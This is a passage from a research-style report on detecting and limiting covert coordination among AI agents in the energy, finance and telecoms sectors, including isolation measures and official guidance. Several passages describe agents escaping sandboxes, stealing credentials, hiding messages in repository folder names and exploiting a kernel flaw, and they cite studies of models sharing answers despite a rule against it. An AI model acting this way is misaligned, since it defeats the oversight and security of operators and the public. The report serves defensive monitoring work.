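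Financial contracts also link the electricity and financial sectors. When power flows from a cheap Australian region to an expensive one, the market operator collects more money than it pays out, and it auctions rights to that surplus. The value of these rights depends on the price difference and the amount of power flowing. Financial firms bought around 30% of the rights for 2025. In the first four rounds of sales for 2027, they bought almost twice as many as in the same rounds for 2025. The regulator warns that a company with both rights and power stations may have a reason to bid in a way that keeps regional prices apart. It plans to compare behaviour in the contract and electricity markets for signs of manipulation, and has begun to collect the contract data it would need. This is a useful precedent for monitoring across sectors, although it covers only two markets that have much in common.

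The physical couplings are just as hard to avoid. A grid control room receives measurements and sends commands over communications networks, and those networks run on electricity. If the telecoms system reroutes traffic and the measurements arrive late, the grid system has to work with old data. According to Khuhro, the Pacific Northwest researchers warn that stale data leads AI agents to invalid answers and possibly to cascading failures. A telecoms outage could therefore change how a grid agent behaves without any message between the two systems. Power cuts and network delays would also reach the defence system. Together with the six price links, these physical couplings would connect eight of the 12 ordered pairs, even if the repository were read-only.

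These couplings often make one system's actions depend on another's without any coordination, and the counterfactual test alone cannot distinguish this dependence from coordination. If the grid system had released more reserve one evening, the price might have fallen and the trading system would have bought at a different time. The trading system's actions depend on the grid system's, but it may only be responding to a public price, as its operator intended. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a related concern that does not require covert behaviour either. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee examined what could happen to markets when agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions.

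Investigators can use the map to work out how much dependence to expect between two systems. If the price, the load and network delays explain the dependence they observe, there is little reason to suspect a hidden channel. If some dependence remains after accounting for all of these, the map may be missing a route.

The map should also record when each link works. Power lines between regions have limited capacity, and when a line is full, prices on either side can diverge. Two systems that respond to each other through regional prices should then become less dependent on each other. If they don't, the investigator has a reason to look for another link between them, though weather or news could still affect both.

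### How maps go wrong

A map can omit a tool because nobody knew it contained an agent. Reid and colleagues observe that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, which brings them to non-technical staff by default. A bank could acquire dozens of agents this way without deciding to buy one. The mapper can find some of them by comparing the map with the logins the bank has issued and its records of outgoing network connections. But an agent inside an approved office suite may connect to the same addresses as the rest of the suite, so somebody also has to check the suite's settings and activity logs. Customers are also starting to send their own agents to companies' services. These agents will never appear in the bank's inventory, so the bank can only look for them in the traffic its services receive.

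Suppliers of suppliers are harder to find. In the British survey, as 凤凰网 reports, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these outside systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A grid company and a bank could therefore buy different products without realising that both products store data with the same third company. An outage may reveal the link, if two systems that appear unconnected on the map fail together, but it would be better to find it sooner. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, calls for financial firms to keep investing in dependency mapping and for technology providers to be more transparent. An operator can also require its suppliers by contract to name their own suppliers.

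A mapper can also wrongly assume that a service is read-only because it exists to supply software, as OpenAI's repository does. Even a service that refuses every upload may let systems signal to each other through their downloads. If all four systems in the example could see traces of each other's downloads, all 12 links would return. The operator can check for this by making a harmless, recognisable change from one system's account and looking for it from each of the others. The test should use the agents' own logins, since an administrator's login may have different rights. If no change shows up, the operator has ruled out only the methods it tried. Agents may find others, as OpenAI's did after the rebuild.

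Even a correct map goes out of date. Rebids in the Australian market rose from 5.4 million in 2020 to 73 million in 2025, so a map from 2020 would describe a very different market. New power lines also change the physical links. In August 2026, the Australian Energy Regulator expected the market operator to add the first direct connection between South Australia and New South Wales to its dispatch software on 1 October. A map from September would not have shown that route. Dating every entry makes old ones easy to spot, and the map should be checked against network traffic again after every change of model, tool or supplier.

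Operators should keep old versions of the map, because an investigator needs the map as it stood when the suspicious events happened. They should also be slow to remove a retired system from the map, because it can still affect other systems for as long as those systems can read something it wrote.

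## Coordination without messages: similar models and shared incentives

A map of links records how information could pass between systems, but tacit coordination requires almost no exchange of information. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each pick a number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and win a prize only if they pick the same one. Players choosing at random would win 1% of the time. People do much better because many of them pick 1, 50 or 100, which stand out and which each player expects the other to notice. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point. For two agents in an electricity market, a round price or the start of an hour could be a focal point.

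### How often copies of one model match

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, put 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, to 301 people and 16 language models. In one version, any valid answer was acceptable. In a second, participants earned a reward only if their answer matched an unseen partner's, and in a third, only if it differed. The table shows how often two independent answers matched.

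| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two models, averaged over all pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Trying to match raised the match rate by 17 percentage points for people, 14 for copies of one model and 16 across all pairs of models. The copies' advantage therefore comes almost entirely from already being alike. When two agents on the same model make the same choice, that is weak evidence of coordination, because copies do so more than half the time even when they have no reason to match.

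However, models do adjust when they have a reason to match, choosing 1 in about 6% of answers when any positive number was acceptable but in 79% when they had to match a partner. They were much worse at avoiding each other. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time even when only different answers earned a reward. This could cause trouble on a grid where hundreds of battery agents should charge at different times. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed the agreement rate by only about two percentage points, so hiding which model the other company uses would offer little protection.

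Aharon and colleagues judge the models less favourably. They tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models' answers matched more often than people's when each simply picked an answer, but this lead narrowed when they tried to match, and people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. Longer reasoning did not help, and one model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. But when the researchers asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models equalled or surpassed people on both sets. Models from one family also matched substantially better than a mixed group, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

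### Finding one another on a shared page

A focal point can also give agents a place to exchange messages. In the 2026 incidents, agents that had arranged nothing beforehand converged on the same repository and the same obscure wiki. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, recreated this on a small scale. Copies of a model took a four-question quiz, each with private notes that held only half the answers. All of them could write to a wiki with no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read another's note only by guessing the page's exact title. The instructions forbade sharing answers and did not mention that the other players were copies.

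The researchers counted how often a copy that lacked an answer got it right after reading it on another copy's page. Averaged over five models, this happened in 17% of cases with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Larger groups do better because a reader needs only one writer to have chosen the title it looks up. If each writer has a 10% chance of having posted the answer where the reader looks, eight independent writers give the reader a 57% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9⁸). A similar calculation, based only on games between two copies, predicted the rate for groups of up to 16 to within about two percentage points. Evaluators can therefore estimate what a moderately large fleet would do by testing only two copies.

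In larger groups the prediction was usually too low, because copies also reacted to traces that others had left. To test this, Tan and colleagues showed pairs of Gemma 3 27B a page from a game with 64 copies, and the share that then posted an answer rose from 20% to 63%. Qwen3-8B reacted differently. In 23 of the 72 pairs where a copy had found only its own note on a page, that copy later stopped using the wiki and guessed. None of the 28 copies that had found another copy's note did so. Old notes can therefore lead more copies to post answers and make readers less likely to stop using the wiki.

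Mixing models reduced coordination but did not prevent it. Two copies of Qwen3-8B chose the same page title 30% of the time and two copies of Gemma did so 64% of the time, while one of each matched only about 5% of the time. In a group that is half Qwen and half Gemma, two randomly chosen copies would therefore match about 26% of the time, compared with an average of 47% in the two single-model groups. Yet forbidden sharing in a mixed group of 16 was only six points below the average of the single-model groups, because copies of the same model still matched with each other. Similarly, a diversity of models across an economy does little to prevent coordination between a bank and a grid company that run the same one.

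The rule against sharing answers reduced sharing in 8 of 14 models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 shared answers in 55% of cases without the rule and never with it. Qwen3-8B shared answers in 62% of cases despite the rule. More capable models did not share more. Operators should include such a rule in an agent's instructions, but they also need to test whether the model obeys it. These figures come from a single quiz, and the largest groups contained only open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

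### Making the same mistakes

Two good systems often make the same decision because it is right, so shared mistakes are better evidence of similarity than shared correct decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the errors of more than 350 models. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for uniform guessing among the three wrong options. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

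Guessing is a lenient baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met would agree on them more often than chance. The differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative. In the set of 349, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about seven percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about eight. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the most striking case, a Google model and one sold by the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so a company could buy both and believe they were independent.

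Correlation matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a grid system and a trading system each fail on 1% of evenings. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of evenings, or about once in 27 years. For correlated failures, the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to two models accepting the same false claim is

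P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00505. Both systems now fail on about 0.5% of evenings, or nearly twice a year, although neither has become less reliable.

Gorbett and colleagues doubt that choosing models from different families helps much. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activations, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. But these models were wrong so often that they would have shared many errors even if their errors had been independent. For two systems that each fail 1% of the time, the same drop in correlation would cut joint failures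 by more than a quarter, from about 0.37% to 0.27%. Nobody knows whether correlations measured on frequent errors also hold for rare ones, but the finding is not a good reason to give up on diversity in reliable systems.

### A market full of similar traders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how such similarity affects a market. They first gave seven models 64 trading situations that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how strongly its orders responded to the gap, and called the part of its behaviour that this response did not explain "non-corrective". They then measured how strongly this non-corrective behaviour was correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models, and found that the correlation was stronger between more capable models.

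The correlation limits how much a market gains from having many traders. If the non-corrective behaviour of each of *N* traders has variance σ², and the average correlation between traders is ρ, the variance of their average is (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ². Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. For the models in the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of traders would remove only about half of the variance. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar lower limit for the losses of a fleet built on one model.

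Two of the conclusions need caution. The non-corrective remainder is not all error, because it includes responses to the trend and to analysts' views, which every model saw and may have interpreted sensibly. Ross and colleagues also report that sharing a provider did not predict correlation, and infer that using more providers would not address the main cause. But their models came from only four companies, which leaves about three same-provider pairs. Kim and colleagues compared far more pairs and did detect an effect of the developer.

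Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market combined one type of AI trader with traders who placed random orders, and the price moved with the balance of buying and selling. The AI traders received a noisy signal of the true value. As their share of the market grew, the price followed the true value more closely. When they made up the whole market, the average remaining error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that scored higher on a general test of knowledge and reasoning had larger errors. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders when it saw a gap between price and value.

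The benefit disappeared when the researchers gave every trader the same false commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30% and told the traders to use a lower estimate. The error then grew with the share of AI traders, and in an all-AI market it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every AI order had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when it was false.

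No trader in this market needed to send a message or predict what another would do. Their behaviour was correlated rather than coordinated, although the order log would show many traders selling together at the wrong moment. An investigator's time would be better spent correcting the false information than looking for a hidden channel. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of model lineage, because all three models failed in much the same way and each had instructions to trade on the false estimate. The researchers ran each condition only three times, and real markets have many linked assets and traders who adapt.

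### High prices without an agreement

Incentives can lead systems to coordinate even if their models have nothing in common. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms compete on price in a simulated market. Although the algorithms could not communicate and nobody told them to collude, they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war that made the cut unprofitable, then gradually returned to high prices.

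Later researchers found similar behaviour in newer systems. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that agents built on language models quickly reached high prices, and that harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied learning algorithms that traded in a simulated financial market. Some earned collusive profits by punishing rivals who traded too aggressively. Others earned them without punishment, because they had all learned the same mistaken caution. An investigator who looks only for price wars would miss the second group. Outside the laboratory, the margins at German petrol stations are the best-known sign of algorithmic coordination. Ballestero and colleagues also cite field evidence that access to generative AI has made behaviour in the cryptocurrency market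 more uniform.

These forms of coordination require a common market, in which each system can affect the other's profits. Coordination through punishment also requires each system to observe what the other did soon enough to respond. Two petrol stations on the same road meet both conditions, but a telecoms agent that routes calls and a bank agent that trades shares do not, however similar their models are.

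The energy and finance sectors overlap in the wholesale electricity market and in contracts whose value depends on its prices. The same generators, batteries and trading firms bid against each other many times a day, so their agents have many chances to learn how the others react. For example, agents at a financial firm with rights to the surplus between two Australian regions, and at a power company in the more expensive region, could each learn to avoid bids that close the price gap. The grid company from the opening example is a less likely partner if its income does not depend on the price. Investigators can considerably shorten their list of suspicious pairs by checking who gains from the same price movement.

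### Traits that pass through training data

Two models can also become more alike after their developers release them. A fine-tuned model inherits habits through the weights of its base model. A less obvious route is subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model by training on output unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait, but a student model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. According to the paper, the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training on those numbers then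 shifts the student in a similar direction. The effect depends on how a particular model represents its concepts, and a direction taken from one model worked much less reliably on numbers from another.

A common origin makes the transfer much stronger but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many student models on numbers from teachers biased toward a particular animal, then compared them with control students. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, with a typical increase among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models started from the same weights but saw their training data in a different order, 47% of students exceeded every control, with a typical increase of six points. Between models with different architectures,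 the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues still observed it under full retraining. Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect can depend on the instructions a model receives. One student named a wolf in 98% of its answers with the instructions used in training and in about 1% with different ones, so a test with the wrong instructions could miss the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's, so testing only for the expected trait can also miss the effect.

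These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and none passed on a convention for coordinating. They do show that filtering the training data for suspicious content is not enough. If a bank's supplier and a grid company's supplier fine-tune the same base model on examples generated by one teacher model, their products could share habits that neither supplier chose or knows about. A record of a model's lineage should therefore include the models that generated its training data.

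### Checking whether a common model is the cause

An operator that suspects its agent and another company's agent depend on each other can check whether their models are the reason, but only with help from the other company or from a regulator that can test both systems.

The check starts with a record of each agent's base model and version, every round of fine-tuning, the source of the data, the agent's standing instructions and the settings that control how random its output is. Where a supplier does not know or disclose one of these details, the operator should enter "unknown", because assuming that two products are unrelated can be misleading, as the Google and Writer models show.

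Next, the operator measures how often the agents make the same mistakes. It gives both agents past situations in which the right decision is now clear, then counts how often both are wrong and how often they make the same mistake. The baseline should come from unrelated models of similar accuracy, since accurate models agree more on errors anyway. Suppose both agents are wrong in 50 of 1,000 situations and make the same mistake in 40 of those 50, while unrelated pairs make the same mistake in 60% of the situations they both get wrong. The operator would expect about 30 matches, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so 40 is strong evidence of unusual similarity. Eight matches out of ten would be weak evidence because the sample is so small. Good systems make few mistakes, so the operator may need thousands of situations or a set chosen to be hard.

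Often nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this problem by putting a claim and its opposite to each model separately, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false, and the method could prove without an answer key that at least 11% were false. It cannot detect errors when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low score does not rule out shared errors.

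Finally, the operator replaces the model in one system with an unrelated one of similar ability and reruns the same period in a simulation with the same data, instructions and goals. If the dependence disappears, the common model probably caused it. If it persists, shared data, incentives or an open channel is more likely. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, Qwen and Gemma rarely chose the same page title, which suggests that a swap can disrupt a convention based on shared habits. But Ballestero and colleagues found that different models can match fairly often when they try, so the operator should try several replacements and expect some dependence to remain.

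The simulation should start without notes or files from earlier agents. Otherwise the new model could use them to continue the old dependence, as happened at OpenAI in July. Both agents should also run live, because a recorded agent cannot react to what the replacement does.

Even a clear result does not prove coordination, because a swap can also end behaviour that was only correlated. The operator still has to run the counterfactual test by changing one agent's actions in the simulation and seeing whether the other responds.

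### What diversity costs

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the risk of a shared foundation model, and that the only remedy is to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. They chose their numbers for illustration, so their work does not show how much to limit that dependence. Using a less capable model also has a downside, which the formula for joint failure can help estimate. The failure rates and correlations below are made up.

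| Pair of systems | Failure rates | Correlation | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same good model | 1% and 1% | 0.5 | 0.51% | 1.5% |
| Two unrelated good models | 1% and 1% | 0.2 | 0.21% | 1.8% |
| A good model and a weaker, unrelated one | 1% and 3% | 0.2 | 0.37% | 3.6% |

Replacing one of the good models with the weaker one cuts joint failures by about a quarter but more than doubles the number of evenings on which something fails. With these numbers, the replacement is worthwhile only if a joint failure does more than about 17 times as much damage as a single one. A joint failure may well be that damaging for a grid control room and the telecoms network it depends on, but this is much less likely for two companies' customer-service agents.

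An unrelated model of equal quality is the better choice, if one exists. But Kim and colleagues and Ross and colleagues both found that capable models resemble each other more, so the correlation between two good models may not fall as far as in the table. A weaker model does not protect against forbidden sharing either, since sharing did not increase with capability in the experiment by Tan and colleagues.

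If the only danger is that agents make the same choice at the same time, adding randomness is easier than adopting a new model. Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies of one model then agreed 12% of the time, compared with about 26% when they had only tried to differ. A battery company could go further and use an ordinary random number generator to spread charging times over several minutes. Randomizing would not help if all the agents had misread the same forecast.

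Operators are unlikely to diversify their models enough on their own. As Ross and colleagues point out, each firm has an incentive to use the most capable model available, even if everybody would be better off with more variety. The firm gets the full benefit of the better model but bears only part of the harm from a joint failure. A regulator that collected lineage records could at least identify the pairs of systems whose joint failure would do the most harm. For those pairs, it may be enough to require one operator to keep an unrelated model installed and tested as a backup. The operator could then use the better model for daily work and have the backup ready for a swap test whenever somebody suspected coordination.

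## Isolating sectors and narrowing the links that remain

Using an unrelated model in one of two systems can remove a tendency they share, but it leaves every channel between them open. Operators can also close these channels or reduce how much information they carry. The measures below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest. Most operators will need several, because the strongest are often impossible on a link the business depends on.

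### Closing links

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) defines a physically separate control network as one that shares no switches, routers or computers with any other network. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the control network and keep the service running. This takes preparation, because control networks often depend on the office network for logins, storage, backups and the correct time. The guidance recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since a partial test can miss some of these dependencies.

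Separating two systems removes the network routes between them but leaves the other connections on the link map, such as the power price and the load on the grid. Staff may also carry files across on USB sticks, or type in what an AI system on another network has recommended. Tacit coordination can also continue.

A data diode is a device that lets data through in only one direction. A grid company can use one to send measurements out of its control network without letting anything back in. An agent on the receiving side then needs another route to reply. The trading system in the opening example has such a route, because its orders move the price.

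Where two-way traffic is necessary, an operator can divide its network into segments and block all outbound traffic except to approved destinations. This keeps an agent from reaching a wiki or file-sharing site directly, but the agent may still be able to reach one through an approved service. OpenAI's July agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through the package repository, which could fetch files from outside. Operators should therefore list everything each approved service can contact and assume that an agent might reach all of it.

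Companies with scattered sites usually have to use a telecoms carrier's network. The Australian Signals Directorate advises them to treat the carrier as potentially hostile and encrypt the traffic with dedicated equipment. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering the traffic, but it does not restrict what agents at the two ends send each other.

Two operators with the same supplier can ask for separate logins and separate copies of the service. With separate logins, the supplier's records show which system did what, and the supplier can withdraw one system's access without stopping the others. But the systems may still see traces of each other inside the service. Separate copies prevent this unless both can fetch material from the same place, such as an outside storage account. In July, agents put a file in such an account and then made OpenAI's repository fetch it.

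Read-only access keeps an agent from leaving messages if the service enforces it. On 26 May, some of OpenAI's agents reached the web through a cache that was supposed to control what they could do. They found six Hugging Face users' login tokens on the internet and used them to send write requests through the cache, creating a repository and setting up a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. To make such a service read-only, the operator has to block any request that could change something at the other end. Even then, agents may be able to signal through the traces their downloads leave.

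### How much a narrow link can carry

If a link has to stay open, the operator can replace free text with fixed fields. For example, a grid company could report its reserve as one of eight levels instead of publishing a written bulletin. This leaves no wording in which to hide messages, or instructions to any agent that reads the report. The sender can still signal through the level it reports and, unless reports follow a fixed schedule, through when it reports.

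The capacity of a link is the most information it can carry in a given time. A choice among *n* values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so an update that reports one of eight levels carries at most three bits. If the link updates every five minutes, or 288 times a day, its capacity is 288 × 3 = 864 bits a day. With two values, such as "normal" and "low", and one update an hour, the capacity falls to 24 bits a day.

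The table compares these two links with a 200-letter written comment, using Claude Shannon's estimate that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter. The 256-bit key is an example of a typical secret that protects encrypted data.

| Link | Bits per day | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send a 100-kilobyte file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 200-letter comment every five minutes | about 57,600 | about 10 minutes | 14 days |
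| Eight values every five minutes | 864 | 7 hours | 2.5 years |
| Two values every hour | 24 | 11 days | 91 years |

The lower two figures hold only if the agent can control only the value of each update. If it can also skip an update, silence becomes a ninth value and the limit rises from 864 to 913 bits a day. If it can instead choose the second each update is sent, it has 300 × 8 = 2,400 possible signals every five minutes. The limit is then 288 × log₂ 2,400, or about 3,230 bits a day, mostly from the timing. An operator can remove this extra capacity by holding the updates and releasing them on a fixed schedule.

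The operator can also prevent the agent from choosing the value. If ordinary software fills in the reported reserve level from meter readings, the agent can change that figure only by changing the actual reserve, which costs money and leaves a record.

A narrow link makes it slow or impractical for agents to exchange files and code, as they did constantly on OpenAI's message board. It does much less to stop them from agreeing on a time or a choice. One bit can settle whether to act today or tomorrow. Nine bits can pick any of the 288 five-minute slots in a day, since 2⁹ = 512, and three more can pick one of eight actions. Even the 24-bit link could therefore carry two messages a day that each set a time and an action.

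However, both agents have to interpret the bits in the same way. They could have agreed on a code earlier, over a wider link, or they could interpret the bits alike because they run on the same model. Narrowing a link may therefore come too late if the systems have exchanged free text for years, and narrowing works better if they use unrelated models.

Rate limits reduce capacity in proportion, so half as many updates carry half as many bits. Delaying updates does not reduce capacity, because the same number of bits still arrives each day, but it does make the information less useful. If the grid company published its reserve levels only after the day's trading had closed, the trading system could not use them to buy ahead of that day's reductions. But the two systems could still make arrangements for the following week, and honest traders would lose information that helps them decide when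 power is needed.

Narrowing a link probably reduces the harm from covert coordination, but it also makes the coordination harder to detect, because a slow channel leaves fewer events in the logs to test.

### OpenAI's two repairs

OpenAI rebuilt its isolation twice in July 2026. The first repair, on 5 and 6 July, removed the shared login and restricted what agents could ask the repository to do. Three early attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt repository failed, so the repair may well have looked successful. But just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached an outside website, and the notes resumed about 16 hours later.

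The repair failed because it addressed the break-in but left the shared repository in place. Agents could still create folders in it without the shared login, and a folder's name can hold a message. The repository software also had other flaws nobody had yet discovered, and on 9 July the rebuilt service issued access tokens valid for a year to users who had not logged in. Removing the shared login was sensible, but OpenAI also needed to stop agents from writing to the repository or give each run its own copy.

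From 20 July, OpenAI blocked research runs from using the repository, and later removed it from their environment. It also required every run to take place inside its own small virtual machine, which separates the agent's code from the computer underneath. The company cut off all outbound traffic at first, then began to allow approved routes. When agents can find routes that their operator does not know about, this is safer than closing only the known routes, as OpenAI had done in early July.

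OpenAI's longer-term design has two independent layers of network controls, one around each sandbox and one around the cluster, so that a single flaw should not open both. High-risk runs are not allowed to reach the internet, even through another service. If their work requires web access, they can use only a cached web service. OpenAI is also preventing runs from changing their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created public entry points into its cloud network, potentially exposing some internal systems to the internet.

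OpenAI's report describes what these changes should achieve but gives no test results. The cached web service could still connect agents if one run can detect what another has requested, so it needs the same check as any other supposedly read-only service. The company plans to have its own models attack the new defences regularly, which should reveal some of the remaining routes.

OpenAI could act this quickly because it controlled the agents, the network and the repository. A bank and a grid company that shared a supplier's repository could each stop using it but could not rebuild it.

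### What official guidance requires

Government agencies already recommend most of these measures, mainly to protect operators from attackers and unreliable AI. The most direct advice is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with US, UK, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. The guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to rule out letting one schedule a grid's reserves. It also recommends that operators give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and refuse access to any agent missing from their register. The agencies further advise validating everything agents receive, limiting their use of resources, separating high-risk agents and denying them write access to logs. The recommendation most relevant to covert coordination is to test regularly whether agents can get around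 communication barriers.

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies advise operators of systems that run physical equipment to send data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing access to the equipment. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and asking vendors whether their products can work without a constant internet connection. With these measures, an agent's advice reaches the equipment mainly through people, who can refuse it but may not notice that it forms part of a pattern.

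According to CISA and its partners, language models typically run in business networks, not control networks. This limits how much emergency isolation would disrupt coordination between agents. *CI Fortify* includes a sample plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company. The company first blocks remote workers from its control systems, then blocks remote access from its own premises, and third cuts every link between control systems and other networks. It then cuts less important links to other operators' control networks, and finally everything else. An agent in the business network would lose its connection to the equipment at the third step, but it could still exchange messages with another company's agent over the internet unless the company closed that route separately.

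The isolation plan is designed for a crisis, but agents could coordinate on ordinary days, when all the links are open. Permanent separation would therefore do more to prevent coordination. The plan would be more useful after an alarm, when the operator needs to disconnect something quickly and already knows what will stop working.

*CI Fortify* is not binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects operators to find it hard to ignore after an incident (*CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*). Some separation is compulsory. In North America, for example, the CIP-005 standard requires operators of the high-voltage grid to put their more important control systems behind an electronic perimeter and block all traffic they have not justified.

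These documents advise each operator on its own systems, but do not set out how two operators should deal with coordination between their agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come closest in the agentic AI guidance, where they warn that a compromised agent could use hidden channels and spread harmful plans to other agents, causing coordinated misbehaviour that is hard to trace. But they describe this as a danger within a multi-agent system that someone has attacked, whereas OpenAI's agents began cooperating without an attacker.

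Reid and colleagues address the gap between operators more directly, in a report that the Australian government commissioned but has not adopted as policy. They distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that operate under agreed rules, and agents that meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The less governance the agents share, the fewer controls an operator can apply by itself. An electricity market has rules and a market operator that can enforce them, so someone could require fixed fields or slower updates. On the German wiki, only a volunteer moderator could act.

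### The case against strict isolation

Infrastructure companies need to exchange information most when something is going wrong. In February 2021, grid operators in Texas cut power to some customers to prevent a wider collapse. Some of the cuts made the electricity shortage worse because they hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, partly because nobody had registered those facilities as critical. Strict isolation would make such mistakes more likely. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that isolation interrupts connections with other utilities and dispatch operators, and tells companies to work through these dependencies with their partners beforehand.

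CISA wants operators to assume that telecoms and other outside connections will be unreliable in a conflict, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Its aim is for essential services to keep running in isolation for weeks or months, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*. A company that has prepared for this can disconnect a suspicious agent with much less disruption. It also needs staff who can run equipment manually, and CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose those skills.

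Software updates and threat warnings often arrive over the links that isolation would close. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took over a machine by exploiting a publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel, the core of its operating system. An isolated machine that misses updates will keep such flaws for longer. Operators can reduce this problem by downloading updates to a server at the edge of the network, checking them there and passing them inwards. Contracts can also hinder isolation. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that CISA has asked suppliers to identify licences that depend on a server connection and could prevent an operator from practising or carrying out isolation.

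The most serious drawback of isolation for detection is that it can remove the data monitors need. If a bank and a grid company both stop using a developer's hosted model and run it on their own machines, they close a possible channel between their agents, but the developer can no longer observe either agent. A one-way link can solve part of this problem by copying each company's logs to a store that the agents can neither read nor change, though somebody still has to compare the two sets of logs.

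Operators would therefore do better to choose measures for each link on their map than to apply strict isolation as a general rule. They should close links that nobody needs. If two companies need a link only in emergencies, they can keep it closed, allow only people to open it, and record each opening. Links in daily use should have separate logins, fixed fields and a fixed schedule, and both companies should keep the logs.

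The power price is a harder link to narrow because no trading or grid company can do it alone. A market operator could limit how often agents change their bids, but batteries are valuable to a grid largely because they respond quickly. If bidding stays fast, defenders will have to look for coordination in the bids.

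## Testing activity logs for unexplained dependence

Activity logs can reveal coordination even when nobody can read the systems' messages. Investigators can use the map of links to estimate how much dependence to expect from known causes, then use statistical tests to check for any dependence beyond that.

### Preparing the logs

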